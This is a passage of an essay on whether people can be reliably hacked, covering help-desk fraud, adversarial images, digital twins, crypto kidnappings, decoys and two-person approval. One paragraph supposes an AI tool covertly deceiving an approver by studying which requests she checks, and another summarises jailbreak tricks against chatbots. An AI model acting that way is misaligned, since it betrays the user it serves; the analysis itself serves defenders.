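Such a procedure is slow, and research on passwords suggests that employees will work around it. Sasse and her co-authors wrote that even a 15-minute reset is too long when an important customer wants a quote immediately, and they found plenty of evidence that employees who could not log in borrowed a colleague's password. The company could reserve the slow procedure for accounts that can approve payments and restore access to other accounts quickly.

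It would also be too expensive for some organisations. Herley put the cost of a password reset by a help-desk agent at $10. If a tenth of the 48 million customers of the American bank Wells Fargo needed one, the resets would cost $48 million, most of his estimate of what phishing cost the whole country in a year. A company with a hundred approvers could probably ask them to visit an office with a passport, but a bank can't ask that of millions of customers. Contractors, like the third-party user in Norman's account, are harder to check because they may work far from the office, and no manager there may know them well enough to recognise an impostor. The company could ask the contractor's own employer to confirm each reset, but an attacker would then have a reason to ring the employer's help desk first.

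## The case that people are hard to compromise reliably

Defenders need to know whether an attacker can compromise people reliably, meaning that the attack works on a person chosen in advance with high probability and little risk of exposure. An impostor who calls a help desk sometimes succeeds, but he gets only one conversation with whoever answers. He may have learned the script she follows, but he can't know whether she spoke to the real account holder that morning or read a warning about such calls last week. If she becomes suspicious, he can't take the call back. The main reason to think reliable compromise is rare is the contrast with attacks on software.

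### Practising on a copy

An attacker who wants to break the company's approval software can install the same version on his own machine and attack it there. If an attempt crashes the program, he can restore the machine and try something else without the company learning of the failure. Once he has an attack that works, he can repeat it until he trusts it, then use it on the company and anyone else who runs that version. The attack may still fail if a target has changed its settings or installed an update, but he can prepare for many of these obstacles in private.

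The attacker can't do any of this with one of the hundred approvers, because he has no copy of her to practise on. If she rejects a forged request, she will remember it and be more suspicious of the next one. She may mention it to a colleague or report it, as some of Cloudflare's employees did. A message that fools her may still fail with the approver at the next desk, who has dealt with that supplier for ten years. The attacker doesn't know her success rate *s*, and each attempt to find out gives her a chance to expose him.

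Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, describe a similar contrast between people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The essay recommends asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which can help catch errors, though an attacker could also use repetition to find a wording that works. People won't put up with being asked the same question so many times. Some of the tricks that make models break their rules resemble social engineering, such as pretending to be someone else, but others wouldn't fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters.

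Schneier and Sanders don't argue that people are hard to compromise, and part of their essay suggests the opposite. They write that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and vary predictably with fatigue and distraction. Casinos rotate their dealers for this reason. An attacker can exploit this by sending his request to a new approver late on a Friday. She is more likely to make mistakes, but he is still far from knowing that she will make the one he needs. The essay also says that people tend to recognise when they don't know enough. An approver who recognises this will probably ask someone.

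### Evolved vigilance

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives an evolutionary reason to expect people to be hard to fool. He argues that if listening had regularly harmed listeners, they would have stopped, and human communication would not have lasted. People therefore evolved what he calls open vigilance. They compare a message with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they tell people what they were already inclined to think. He also expects tired or distracted people to fall back on their existing beliefs, contrary to the common idea that they will believe anything.

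His argument applies best to attempts to change someone's convictions or loyalties. Payment fraud requires much less persuasion. The approver already believes that suppliers sometimes change banks, so a forged request can be consistent with everything she knows. It also appears to come from someone she has good reason to trust. The Arup employee on the deepfaked video call may have checked the right things, but the criminals had faked them. The vigilance Mercier describes makes the deeper hacks in Armstrong's list harder, but it protects less against a single deceptive request.

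### Steering choices in a game

If people were too varied or too changeable to exploit, an attack prepared on one group should fail on another. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested almost exactly this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a program, which they called an adversary, to steer people's choices. It needed far too many practice rounds to train on people directly, because people respond slowly, so they recorded people doing a task normally and trained a neural network to predict their next choice. The adversary practised on that network, and then the researchers tried it on new people.

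The first task came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched to compare qualitative psychological principles with quantitative models of choice as ways to influence people. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a smiley face appeared when a choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to make people prefer one square, fixed in advance, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each.

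Dezfouli and colleagues built their model from the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. They picked the target square 70 per cent of the time on average, although equal rewards might have suggested 50 per cent. The adversary placed rewards on the target square when a participant was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when she was unlikely to choose that one. It fed each choice into the model as she made it, so it could adapt to her without any prior data on her. If she tended to switch squares after finding no reward, for example, it placed a reward behind the square she had just left.

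The attack worked much less well on a different kind of learner. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but got the model of human choices to do so only 58.1 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on human data got the algorithm to choose the target 55.2 per cent of the time. People evidently have enough in common that an attacker can train an attack on some of them and use it on others.

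In the second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and didn't see how anyone responded. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order, a difference of about one error every 160 trials.

The third task was closer to a confidence trick. In each of ten rounds, participants received 20 units of money and could hand some of it to a partner. The experimenter tripled whatever they handed over, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings played the partner against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalise the two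 players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

These experiments show that attackers can sometimes rehearse on people. But the adversary controlled every reward or symbol that the participants saw. The participants had no colleague to ask and no reason to end the game, so the exposure rate *d* was zero by design. They also had no prior reason to prefer one square to the other, so raising the rate at which they chose one of them from 50 to 70 per cent doesn't show that the same method could persuade an approver to do something she has good reason to refuse.

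Outside the laboratory, someone else might notice the manipulation even if its target doesn't. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) analyses such reward schedules using very small neural networks and proposes a way to audit systems for covert steering. An auditor could then examine how a system hands out rewards without relying on user complaints.

### Pictures that change what people see

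An attacker can compute a small change to a picture that makes an image-recognition program misidentify it, for example by labeling a panda as a gibbon. Researchers long assumed that these adversarial images didn't work on people. If they did, an attacker might be able to develop them on a computer model of human vision and then use them on people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten neural networks to compute changes to pictures, adding a layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures. When neither available answer was right, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane, the alteration influenced which one they chose.

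The effect varied from person to person. The researchers also tested the same alterations turned upside down, to check that the upright ones did more than reduce image quality. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright version, and the other 13 did as well or better. With no time limit, people generally recognised the animal correctly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, they showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Sometimes the picture did not show a cat, so people had to decide which of two omelettes was more cat-like. On average, participants' choices matched the networks' predictions about 4 to 6 percentage points more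 often than chance. In one of the experiments, the smallest alteration changed no colour value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and participants made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time. A neural network not used to create the alterations made the predicted choice 85.3 per cent of the time.

A 2-percentage-point bias in people's choices is no use to a thief who needs one person's approval, but it would move about 20,000 people if a million made the same choice. Veerabadran and colleagues make this point in general terms. They also ask whether subtle image changes could make a politician look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

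Agreement between people and networks also depends on how researchers ask the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) examined cruder images, including a fluorescent orange curve that a network classified with high confidence as a volcano. In an earlier study, people had often guessed the network's answer. The new experiment added a lighter, a missile and a table lamp to the choices, all of which have a similar orange shape. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, the paper concluded that the agreement is weak and depends on the images chosen and the design of the experiment.

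*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports the strongest effects. The researchers computed alterations to pictures using networks trained to resist small alterations, on the theory that whatever still fooled these networks might also fool people. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animals or groups of animals. At the largest alteration in the main tests, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Disruption was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Alterations computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect on people.

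These alterations are small by the mathematical measure of distance that Gaziv and colleagues used, but they may still be visible. The largest, if spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a picture, would change each value by about 8 per cent of its range. An altered picture of a dog may really contain something shaped like a bird, in which case "bird" is a reasonable answer. The 60 per cent figure is an average over many people and pictures, so an attacker could expect to mislead most viewers but would not know in advance whether a particular viewer would be misled.

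Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to predict how individual people would read ambiguous images. They generated handwritten digits that could be read in two ways, such as 3 or 7, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. Training a network on everyone's answers made it about 20 per cent more accurate on these digits. Adding one person's answers improved its predictions for that person by about another 5 per cent. The predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people.

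The researchers then brought 18 people into the laboratory, had each judge 500 digits, and used individual models to design new digits that one member of a pair would see as, for instance, a 3 and the other as a 7. Compared with the earlier images, the share of digits that divided a pair between the two intended readings rose by about 3 per cent. When a digit did divide them, each person saw the intended number about 12 per cent more often than before. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to rehearsing on a chosen person, and it needed hundreds of that person's judgements to gain a modest advantage on images that were already ambiguous. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applied a similar method to facial expressions with 66 participants, and proposed that people also differ in where they draw the line between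 expressions.

### Rehearsing on a simulated person

One objection to this argument is that a good enough model of a person would give an attacker a copy to test on. The attacker could try a thousand messages on the model, reset it after each failure, and send the real person only the one that worked. Several companies already sell "digital twins", language models that receive personal information about someone and answer as that person would.

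Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how closely digital twins match the people they are modeled on. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, preferences and background, which took almost two and a half hours to complete. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes and asked the twins the questions from those studies too.

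On a scale where 100 per cent means identical answers, the twins scored 74.8 per cent, only 11.9 points above the 62.9 per cent from random guessing. The same language model scored 73.4 per cent with no personal information and 74.6 per cent with only basic facts such as age, income and religion, so more than two hours of questions added almost nothing to the accuracy of individual answers.

The twins were somewhat better at ranking people. Across participants, the correlation between twins' and humans' answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for models that had only the basic facts. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and one trained to predict human behaviour, but all performed modestly at best.

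Some of the errors would seriously matter to a fraudster. The twins knew more than the people they copied and gave more rational answers, so a trick that failed on the twin might well work on the person. They were also more likely to say that people can be trusted, which might make a request look safer to send than it was. The twins showed the effect that psychologists have reported in people in a classic experiment on default options, but not in a new version of it, probably because the language model had been trained on published accounts of the classic one. An attacker could easily mistake this recall of published results for insight into his target.

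An earlier study reported more favourable results for twins of more than 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public, and that the study's higher correlations compare answers across questions for one person, not across people for one question. For personality tests, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stayed close to population averages, so a low average error did not show that a model had captured the individual's personality. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

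Even a perfect copy would have limits, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. In their first test, the twins that Peng and colleagues used were 72 per cent accurate. That was 88 per cent of people's accuracy in reproducing their own earlier answers, so people must have scored about 82 per cent. An attacker who rehearsed on an exact, month-old copy of an approver would still have to guess her current mood and workload, and what she had heard since.

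The attacker would also need data on the right kind of decision. Wei and colleagues had 500 judgements of ambiguous digits from each person they tried to influence. If the company's hundred approvers handle 200 changes of bank details a year, each makes only about two such decisions a year. An approver's e-mails and answers to a personality test would help only if they predicted how she responds to forged requests. The attacker would have to simulate her colleagues too, since she might ask one of them for advice.

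An attack also puts the target in an unusual situation, where Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary behaviour may predict badly. They suggest trying the attack, retraining the model on the results and repeating until the attack works. That is practical with volunteers, but a fraudster who did it to an approver would be back to making failed attempts that she could remember and report.

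An attacker may not need a model this good if he doesn't mind whom he deceives. Suppose susceptibility to fraud follows a bell curve among the hundred approvers, and twins predict it with a correlation of 0.20. The approver with the highest predicted score would, on average, be about half a standard deviation more susceptible than the rest, which would rank roughly thirty-first of the hundred. The twins would therefore help him choose a target but wouldn't find him the easiest one. Basic facts about each approver would do nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.145.

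A program that an approver uses every day would have better opportunities to deceive her than an outside fraudster would. If it prepared routine requests for her, it could record which ones she checked and which she approved immediately, and vary their wording and timing for months. She might reject some, but she would have no reason to report an ordinary request with a mistake in it.

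## The case for leaving people easier to influence

No security researcher appears to defend making people easier to hack as a general aim, but there are a handful of narrower arguments. The first is that people who can't be manipulated may not be persuaded by good reasons either. The second is that resistance can turn a theft into an assault. The other two are about influencing which target an attacker chooses. A defender can plant fake employees who are easy to fool, or leave the easiest way in where it is watched most closely. Only the first argument involves accepting a weakness in real people's judgement. The others are for making people less worth attacking or attacks easier to detect.

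### Openness to good reasons

People who reject every message also reject the true ones. Someone approving a supplier's payment request can avoid this by phoning the supplier to verify it, but moral and political beliefs can't be checked this way.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has considered how people could protect their values from AI systems built to change them. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but that would have to include contact with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them. Dai thinks his own moral views still need to develop, and he would lose the conversations that help them do so. Someone who is certain that he already has the right values would lose nothing by telling his AI to block any message that might change them. The most dogmatic people would then be the best protected, which is a problem for anyone who measures security by how hard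 people are to influence.

Dai thinks manipulation is easier to learn than to filter out, though a filter that removed only manipulation would solve the problem. A manipulator can check whether his target has accepted the new values or started acting on them, so an AI can learn manipulation by trial and error. The defender has no such test, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful discussion. Experience can also be a legitimate influence, even without an argument. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he voluntarily underwent it, and then he quickly changed his mind. Someone hardened against everything except explicit argument might have kept the old opinion.

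Dai's writing also supports the case for hardening. He suspects that people's values make sense only in a small range of familiar situations, and that some arguments are wrong but extremely persuasive. One critic replied that explicit reasoning should help people notice when something is off, and that it has worked well in environments far from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He expected the check to fail against an AI that searched hard for a way around it, and cited cults and Nazism as cases where people had already found one. Both sides argued from intuition, and neither offered experiments.

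His own suggestion is that people deliberate in a safe, familiar setting and take on new experiences only when they are ready, which isn't the same as being gullible. His example is a computer emulation of a human brain, so the idea is some way from practical use. But an organisation can copy part of it by separating hearing an argument from acting on it. An approver could listen to anyone about anything, as long as her decision took effect the next day and she had talked it over with a colleague. A manipulator would gain less from persuading her, and she would not have to distrust everyone who tried to persuade her.

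The openness argument is therefore a reason for defenders to judge any hardening measure by how people respond to true messages as well as false ones, especially since some training makes people distrust both. It doesn't justify leaving people unable to tell the two apart.

### Why bank staff hand over the money

Banks commonly tell their staff to do what an armed robber says. A cashier who refuses may be hurt or killed, and the cash in her drawer isn't worth that. The robber's success rate *s* against her is close to 100 per cent, as the bank intends.

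The bank instead limits its losses by keeping little cash in the drawers and the rest in a safe with a time lock, which stays shut until a set hour or opens only some minutes after somebody enters the code. The cashier can't shorten the wait, whatever the robber threatens. He can leave with the cash in the drawer or wait for the safe to open while the police are on their way. So he can easily coerce her, but he gets very little by doing it.

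This protects the cashier as well as the money only if the robber knows about the lock before he comes in, for example from a notice on the door. If he first hears of it from a frightened cashier, he may think she is lying.

A company with a hundred approvers could similarly hold every payment to a new account for a day, tell approvers to agree to anything under threat, and let any colleague cancel the payment during the delay. Approvers would need neither courage nor skill at spotting lies. But the delay would have to last longer than an attacker could control the approver, and the company would have to keep the attacker from threatening the colleagues who could cancel.

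### A password that its owner can't reveal

Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, tried another way to make coercion useless. They imagined an attacker who captures someone with access to a high-security building, steals her electronic pass, fakes her fingerprints and threatens her until she gives up her password. Cryptographers call this a rubber-hose attack. To prevent it, the researchers stored the password as a skill. The captive can't reveal the password because she can't put it into words, just as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

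The user learns the password by playing a computer game. Circles fall down six columns, and she presses the matching key as each circle reaches the bottom. Most of the circles follow a hidden, repeating sequence of 30 keys. Every possible pair of different keys occurs in the sequence exactly once, so no key or pair is more common than another, which makes the pattern hard to notice. About 248 billion sequences meet this condition. After 3,780 circles, which take 30 to 45 minutes, she plays her own sequence better than an unfamiliar one.

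To log in, she plays for another five or six minutes, with her sequence mixed in among two others. The system lets her in if

*p*₀ > (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 + *σ*,

where *p*₀ is the share of keys she gets right on her own sequence, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are her shares on the other two, and *σ* is a margin big enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

In a first experiment with 35 people, scores immediately after training averaged 79.2 per cent on the trained sequence and 70.6 per cent on the others. But a login system has to recognise individuals, and the difference was statistically reliable for only 25 of the 35. The later journal version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* reports that it was reliable for 15 of 32 people after a week, and for 49 of 80 after two weeks with a test twice as long. By that standard, the longer test would have rejected almost four in ten legitimate users.

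The secret was better protected. Participants rated their own sequence slightly more familiar than new ones, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 5.15, but that is far from being able to recite 30 keys. The researchers also tried to extract the sequence in pieces by testing 34 people on every possible run of three keys. Participants got 73.9 per cent right on runs from their own sequence and 73.2 per cent on the rest, a difference too small to help an attacker.

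This protects the password but not its owner. If the system accepted remote logins, an attacker could force her to play the game and then take over the session. Bojinov and colleagues therefore designed it for an entrance where a guard can check that a real person is playing without electronic help. The attacker has to play the game himself, and guards can detain him if he fails. Much of the protection thus comes from a high exposure rate *d*. The system would not protect an approver with a thief standing behind her chair, because she can log in and approve the payment for him.

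The design's success also depends on what the attacker believes. He can't tell a captive who is unable to reveal her password from one who is refusing, so he may keep hurting her to find out. A bank has less of this problem because it can advertise its time lock, and robbers already know that such locks exist.

### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

Someone who holds a lot of cryptocurrency is like a cashier whose safe has no time lock. With her secret key, she can send all of it to a stranger within minutes, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Keeping the key on an offline device makes remote theft much harder, but a robber can still force her to unlock it at gunpoint, which people in the industry call a "wrench attack". If attackers simply moved to the easiest method, better protection for keys would lead to more violent attacks on their owners.

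CoinGeek's *Rise in wrench attacks tied to foreign networks* reports that the security firm CertiK counted 72 verified wrench attacks worldwide in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before. France had 19 of them and the United States 8. David Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for keeping keys offline. In January 2025, kidnappers took him and his wife from their home in central France and demanded €10 million from his business partner.

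*France Is World's Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners* (Comben, 2026) reports that the French Interior Ministry recorded 90 cases between January and mid-August 2026. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 19, because it includes threats and extortion and the ministry began keeping these records only in January 2026. Chainalysis, an analysis firm, counted 30 publicly known violent incidents in France up to the middle of the year, though it thought the true number was almost certainly higher.

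Data leaks are a rival explanation for the rise. Eric Jardine, the head researcher at Chainalysis, told Comben that a large data breach was very likely behind it. A tax official in the Paris area had leaked personal details and cryptocurrency holdings of French taxpayers in 2024, and Chainalysis recorded a surge in attacks from late November of that year. In January 2026, a breach at Waltio, a company that prepares cryptocurrency tax reports, affected some 50,000 users. Leaks like these would lead to more kidnappings even if keys were no better protected than before. Both explanations could be true, since a list of names and addresses is more useful to a kidnapper if force is the quickest way to get the money. But the timing supports the leak explanation, and there is no comparable evidence that secure devices drove criminals to violence.

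The attackers seem likelier to be violent criminals who found richer victims than computer criminals who changed their methods. According to a French police memo described by CoinGeek, organisers abroad use middlemen to recruit people mostly under 30, often already known to the police for theft, violence or drug trafficking. Asianet Newsable's *France Emerges As Global Epicenter For Crypto Kidnappings* (2026) reports that the 25 people charged after a police sweep in May 2025 were all between 16 and 23. Counts of kidnappings alone can't test for displacement, which would require comparing these attacks with remote thefts from similar holders over the same years.

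The choice of victims is better evidence about defences. According to the Chainalysis figures, relatives and acquaintances accounted for 25 to 30 per cent of violent incidents worldwide by early 2026, and more than 40 per cent in France. One gang held a French magistrate and her 67-year-old mother for about 30 hours. The magistrate's partner had a senior position at a cryptocurrency start-up.

A password that the partner couldn't reveal would not have helped the two women, because the kidnappers wanted him to make the payment himself. A one-day delay on withdrawals would have run out before anyone found them. A longer delay, or a rule that a second person must consent, might deter kidnappers who knew about it in advance, but it could prolong the captivity of someone already taken. The bank's arrangement works partly because robbers can't stay in the building for 30 hours.

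### Decoys that give way

A decoy is a fake employee or account that exists only for attackers to find. The company could add ten invented approvers to its staff directory, with ordinary names, job titles and e-mail addresses but no power to approve anything. No supplier has a reason to write to them, so a message asking one of them to change bank details is almost certainly fraudulent. The security team can take such a message seriously, which is harder with reports from real staff, since most staff reports at Cloudflare turned out to be harmless.

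Decoy software could also answer the thief, appear to approve his request and record the bank account he wants the money sent to. He would think he had succeeded and might wait a day or two for the payment while the company warned its staff and the bank.

The thief's chance of hitting a decoy rises with the number of people he tries. If he picks one of the 110 names at random, the chance is 9 per cent. If he picks ten, the chance of hitting at least one decoy is about 63 per cent, and if he writes to everybody, he is certain to hit one. The decoys don't make real approvers any easier or harder to deceive.

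Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, described an early use of the method in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). In 1986 he discovered an intruder using the laboratory's machines to search military networks, but the intruder never stayed connected long enough for anyone to trace the call to its source. Stoll filled an account with invented documents about a missile-defence network, supposedly kept by a fictitious secretary. The intruder stayed to read them, and technicians traced him to Hanover in West Germany. Some months later, a man in Pittsburgh wrote to the secretary asking for more documents, which suggested that the intruder was passing on what he found.

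Stoll's decoy worked on somebody he was already watching, and decoys that nobody touched are less likely to be written about. Decoys are also weakest against the best-informed attackers. A thief who has read months of a supplier's correspondence knows which approvers reply to it, and a bribed employee could give him a list of the colleagues she has met. Decoys work best against an attacker who tries many people in turn, who is also the one who benefits most from having a hundred approvers to choose from.

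### Leaving the easiest path where it is best watched

Steering applies the same idea to a whole route. The defender leaves open the route that attackers find easiest and watches it closely, so that attackers don't look for one that nobody watches.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* comes closest to a published defence, arguing that detection is more important than prevention. It cites a remark by the computer scientist Butler Lampson that your house escapes burglary "not because you have a lock, but because you have an alarm". Its example is someone who asks an AI model for help with a weapon. If the model refuses, a determined person will look for help elsewhere. He needs to get past the refusals only once, but if somebody is monitoring his requests, every one of them has to escape notice. The essay still calls prevention essential, and it doesn't propose leaving anything deliberately weak, as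 steering does.

Leaving people easier to influence would make sense in some cases. Suppose a company's staff accept 4 per cent of forged e-mail requests, and a phone call to the supplier then stops 95 per cent of those, so one attempt in 500 succeeds. If the company bans e-mail requests and the same thieves turn to a help desk that accepts one in 50 fraudulent calls with no further check, each attempt becomes ten times as likely to succeed. The company would have done better to keep the e-mail route open until it had fixed the help desk.

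The calculation assumes that the thieves would switch, but the evidence from cryptocurrency leaves it unclear how readily criminals do. It also assumes that someone responds to the alarm, which Target's security team failed to do. A thief who has already bought an approver's stolen session won't take the watched path just because it exists.

Even where steering works, the company gains nothing from approvers who really are easy to fool. Thieves take the route because it is open and looks easy, and a careful approver gives the company one more chance to catch them. If the company kept real employees unprepared so that thieves would keep trying them, it would be using those employees as bait, and they would take the blame whenever the alarm failed. The company can use an invented approver as bait instead, which deceives only the thief.

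## When the weakest-link rule holds for people

Steering thieves towards a watched route works only if they compare routes and take the easiest. The weakest-link rule depends on the same assumption. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, cites a textbook version called the Principle of Easiest Penetration, under which defenders must assume that an intruder will use any way in he can find. How well this describes attacks on people depends on what the attacker knows and how many people he can try.

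### The cheapest path

Suppose a thief can reach the company's supplier payments by several paths, and path *k* would cost him *c*ₖ, including his failures along the way. If he knows every path and its cost, he takes the cheapest, so the company's security is

*S* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, …).

Suppose an attacker would need 7 days to deceive an approver, 12 to buy and use a stolen login, and 30 to break the approval software. The company's security is then 7 days, the time the fastest attack takes. Making the software twice as hard to break leaves it at 7 days. If training triples the time needed to deceive an approver, from 7 days to 21, security rises only to 12, because the attacker will buy a login instead. A company that knew these times would have stopped training once deceiving an approver took 12 days. After that, each extra day of security would require making both deception and the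 use of a stolen login take a day longer.

The steps within one path work differently because an attacker has to complete all of them, so the effort adds up. A thief who gets a payment approved may still have to get the money past the bank's fraud checks, and making either step harder makes the whole path harder. People can therefore be the weakest step in a path that is not the easiest one, as in the attack on Cloudflare, where the stolen passwords were not enough.

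The formula also measures only the cost of getting in, not the damage that follows. The essay *weakest link fallacy* argues that a properly designed system does not fail when its weakest link does. In one of its examples, a criminal can abuse a payment card repeatedly, but only until the card's number reaches the blacklist stored in card readers, which usually keeps the damage acceptably small.

### Careful people and free riders

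Management can set the rules for approvals, but each approver decides how carefully to read a request. Her decision may depend on how well her colleagues would protect the company without her. Economists study this as a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them. People tend to supply too little of a public good because each can free-ride, leaving the work to others.

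How much people free-ride depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually added the efforts together, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also considered goods that depend on the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). He found that, compared with the usual case, the tendency to contribute too little is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort, but if its height is uneven, the enemy will cross at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, its defense depends on the highest one.

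In Varian's model, person *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, which costs her *c*ᵢ per unit, and receives a benefit *v*ᵢ if the system works. She maximises

*v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts. When efforts add up, she stops working once another unit would cost her more than it gained her. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost stops last, so she ends up doing all the work and everyone else free-rides on her.

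When security depends on the least careful person, any effort beyond hers is wasted. Each person matches the others' care until more is no longer worth it to her, so the person who benefits least from care relative to its burden sets the highest level the group will reach. The group can also settle below that level, even at zero, because nobody gains by being careful alone. Varian found that the group avoids this if people act in turn and can see what those before them did.

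In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions on people who contributed one after another. Participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicted.

If any approver can redirect a payment alone, the company depends on its least careful approver. She can't rely on her colleagues to be careful for her, but she may still have little reason to be careful, because the loss falls mainly on the company. Varian found that under this rule, larger groups are less reliable when people differ, because they are more likely to include someone who finds it hard to be careful. Reporting an attack is closer to the best-shot rule, because one early report can protect everybody, so each employee is tempted to assume that someone else has sent it.

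Varian also asked who should pay when the system fails. If one person must compensate another for every failure, the person being compensated has no reason to take care. That does no harm where one person's effort is enough, but it does in a weakest-link system, which needs effort from everyone. For these systems he recommended a negligence rule, under which people pay only if they took less than a set amount of care. In the company, an approver who skipped the phone call to the supplier would be at fault. One who made the call and still believed the fraudster would not be, so she would have little reason to hide her mistake.

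### One approver or two

Let each approver have a success rate *s* of 3 per cent, and suppose that their responses are independent, so that one person's mistake tells the thief nothing about the next person. He sends a forged request to all hundred. If any one of them can approve it alone, his chance of success is

1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95.2 per cent.

The approvers in this example are equally reliable, and each rejects 97 forgeries in 100. The company still almost certainly loses its money, because the thief has a hundred chances and needs only one to succeed. He doesn't have to know who will make the mistake. If training halved *s* to 1.5 per cent, which would be an impressive result, he would still succeed 77.9 per cent of the time.

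Now suppose that a payment needs two approvals and that any two of the hundred can give them. The thief fails only if nobody falls for the request or exactly one person does, so his chance is

1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰ − 100*s*(1 − *s*)⁹⁹ = 80.5 per cent.

That is a small improvement for a rule that doubles the work. But if the company divides the approvers into 50 fixed pairs, and accepts two approvals only when they come from partners, he has to deceive both members of the same pair. The chance of that is *s*² for each pair, or 9 in 10,000, and over all the pairs it is

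1 − (1 − *s*²)⁵⁰ = 4.4 per cent.

The thief deceives three approvers on average under either version of the two-person rule. If any two approvers will do, those three give him three usable pairs. Under fixed pairing, each of those pairs has only a 1 in 99 chance of being partners, because a hundred people can form 4,950 pairs and only 50 of them are partners.

The table also shows results for a company that cuts its approvers to ten. Each figure is the thief's chance of success if he tries everyone.

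| Who can approve | *s* = 3% | *s* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100 | 95.2% | 77.9% |
| Any two of 100 | 80.5% | 44.3% |
| 50 fixed pairs | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Any one of 10 | 26.3% | 14.0% |
| Any two of 10 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 fixed pairs | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Training makes each mistake less likely, but pairing helps far more here because it makes most mistakes harmless. Training also helps more once the pairs exist. Halving *s* cuts the thief's chance by less than a fifth when any approver can act alone, but by about three-quarters when he needs both partners in a pair. The company may do best with ten approvers, any two of whom can approve a payment together. That is slightly safer than 50 fixed pairs, and payments don't have to wait when someone's partner is on holiday.

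These figures assume the thief can try everyone before anybody stops him, so they overstate his chances wherever staff report failed attempts. They also cover only attacks on the approvers. If one help-desk employee can reset both partners' accounts, the thief needs to deceive only her. Under the minimum-cost rule, pairing then helps the company only up to the point where the help desk becomes the easier way in.

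Two-person approval also gives each approver less reason to be careful. Since either partner can stop a fraud, a pair's defence resembles best shot, where free riding is worst. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that organisations which assign extra people to a key task can become less reliable for this reason. Fixed pairs lose their advantage over single approval only when (1 − *s*²)⁵⁰ falls to 0.97¹⁰⁰, which happens when *s* reaches 24 per cent and each approver is eight times easier to deceive. That seems unlikely for someone who still reads the requests, but easily possible for someone who approves whatever her partner has approved.

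### When one lie works on both partners

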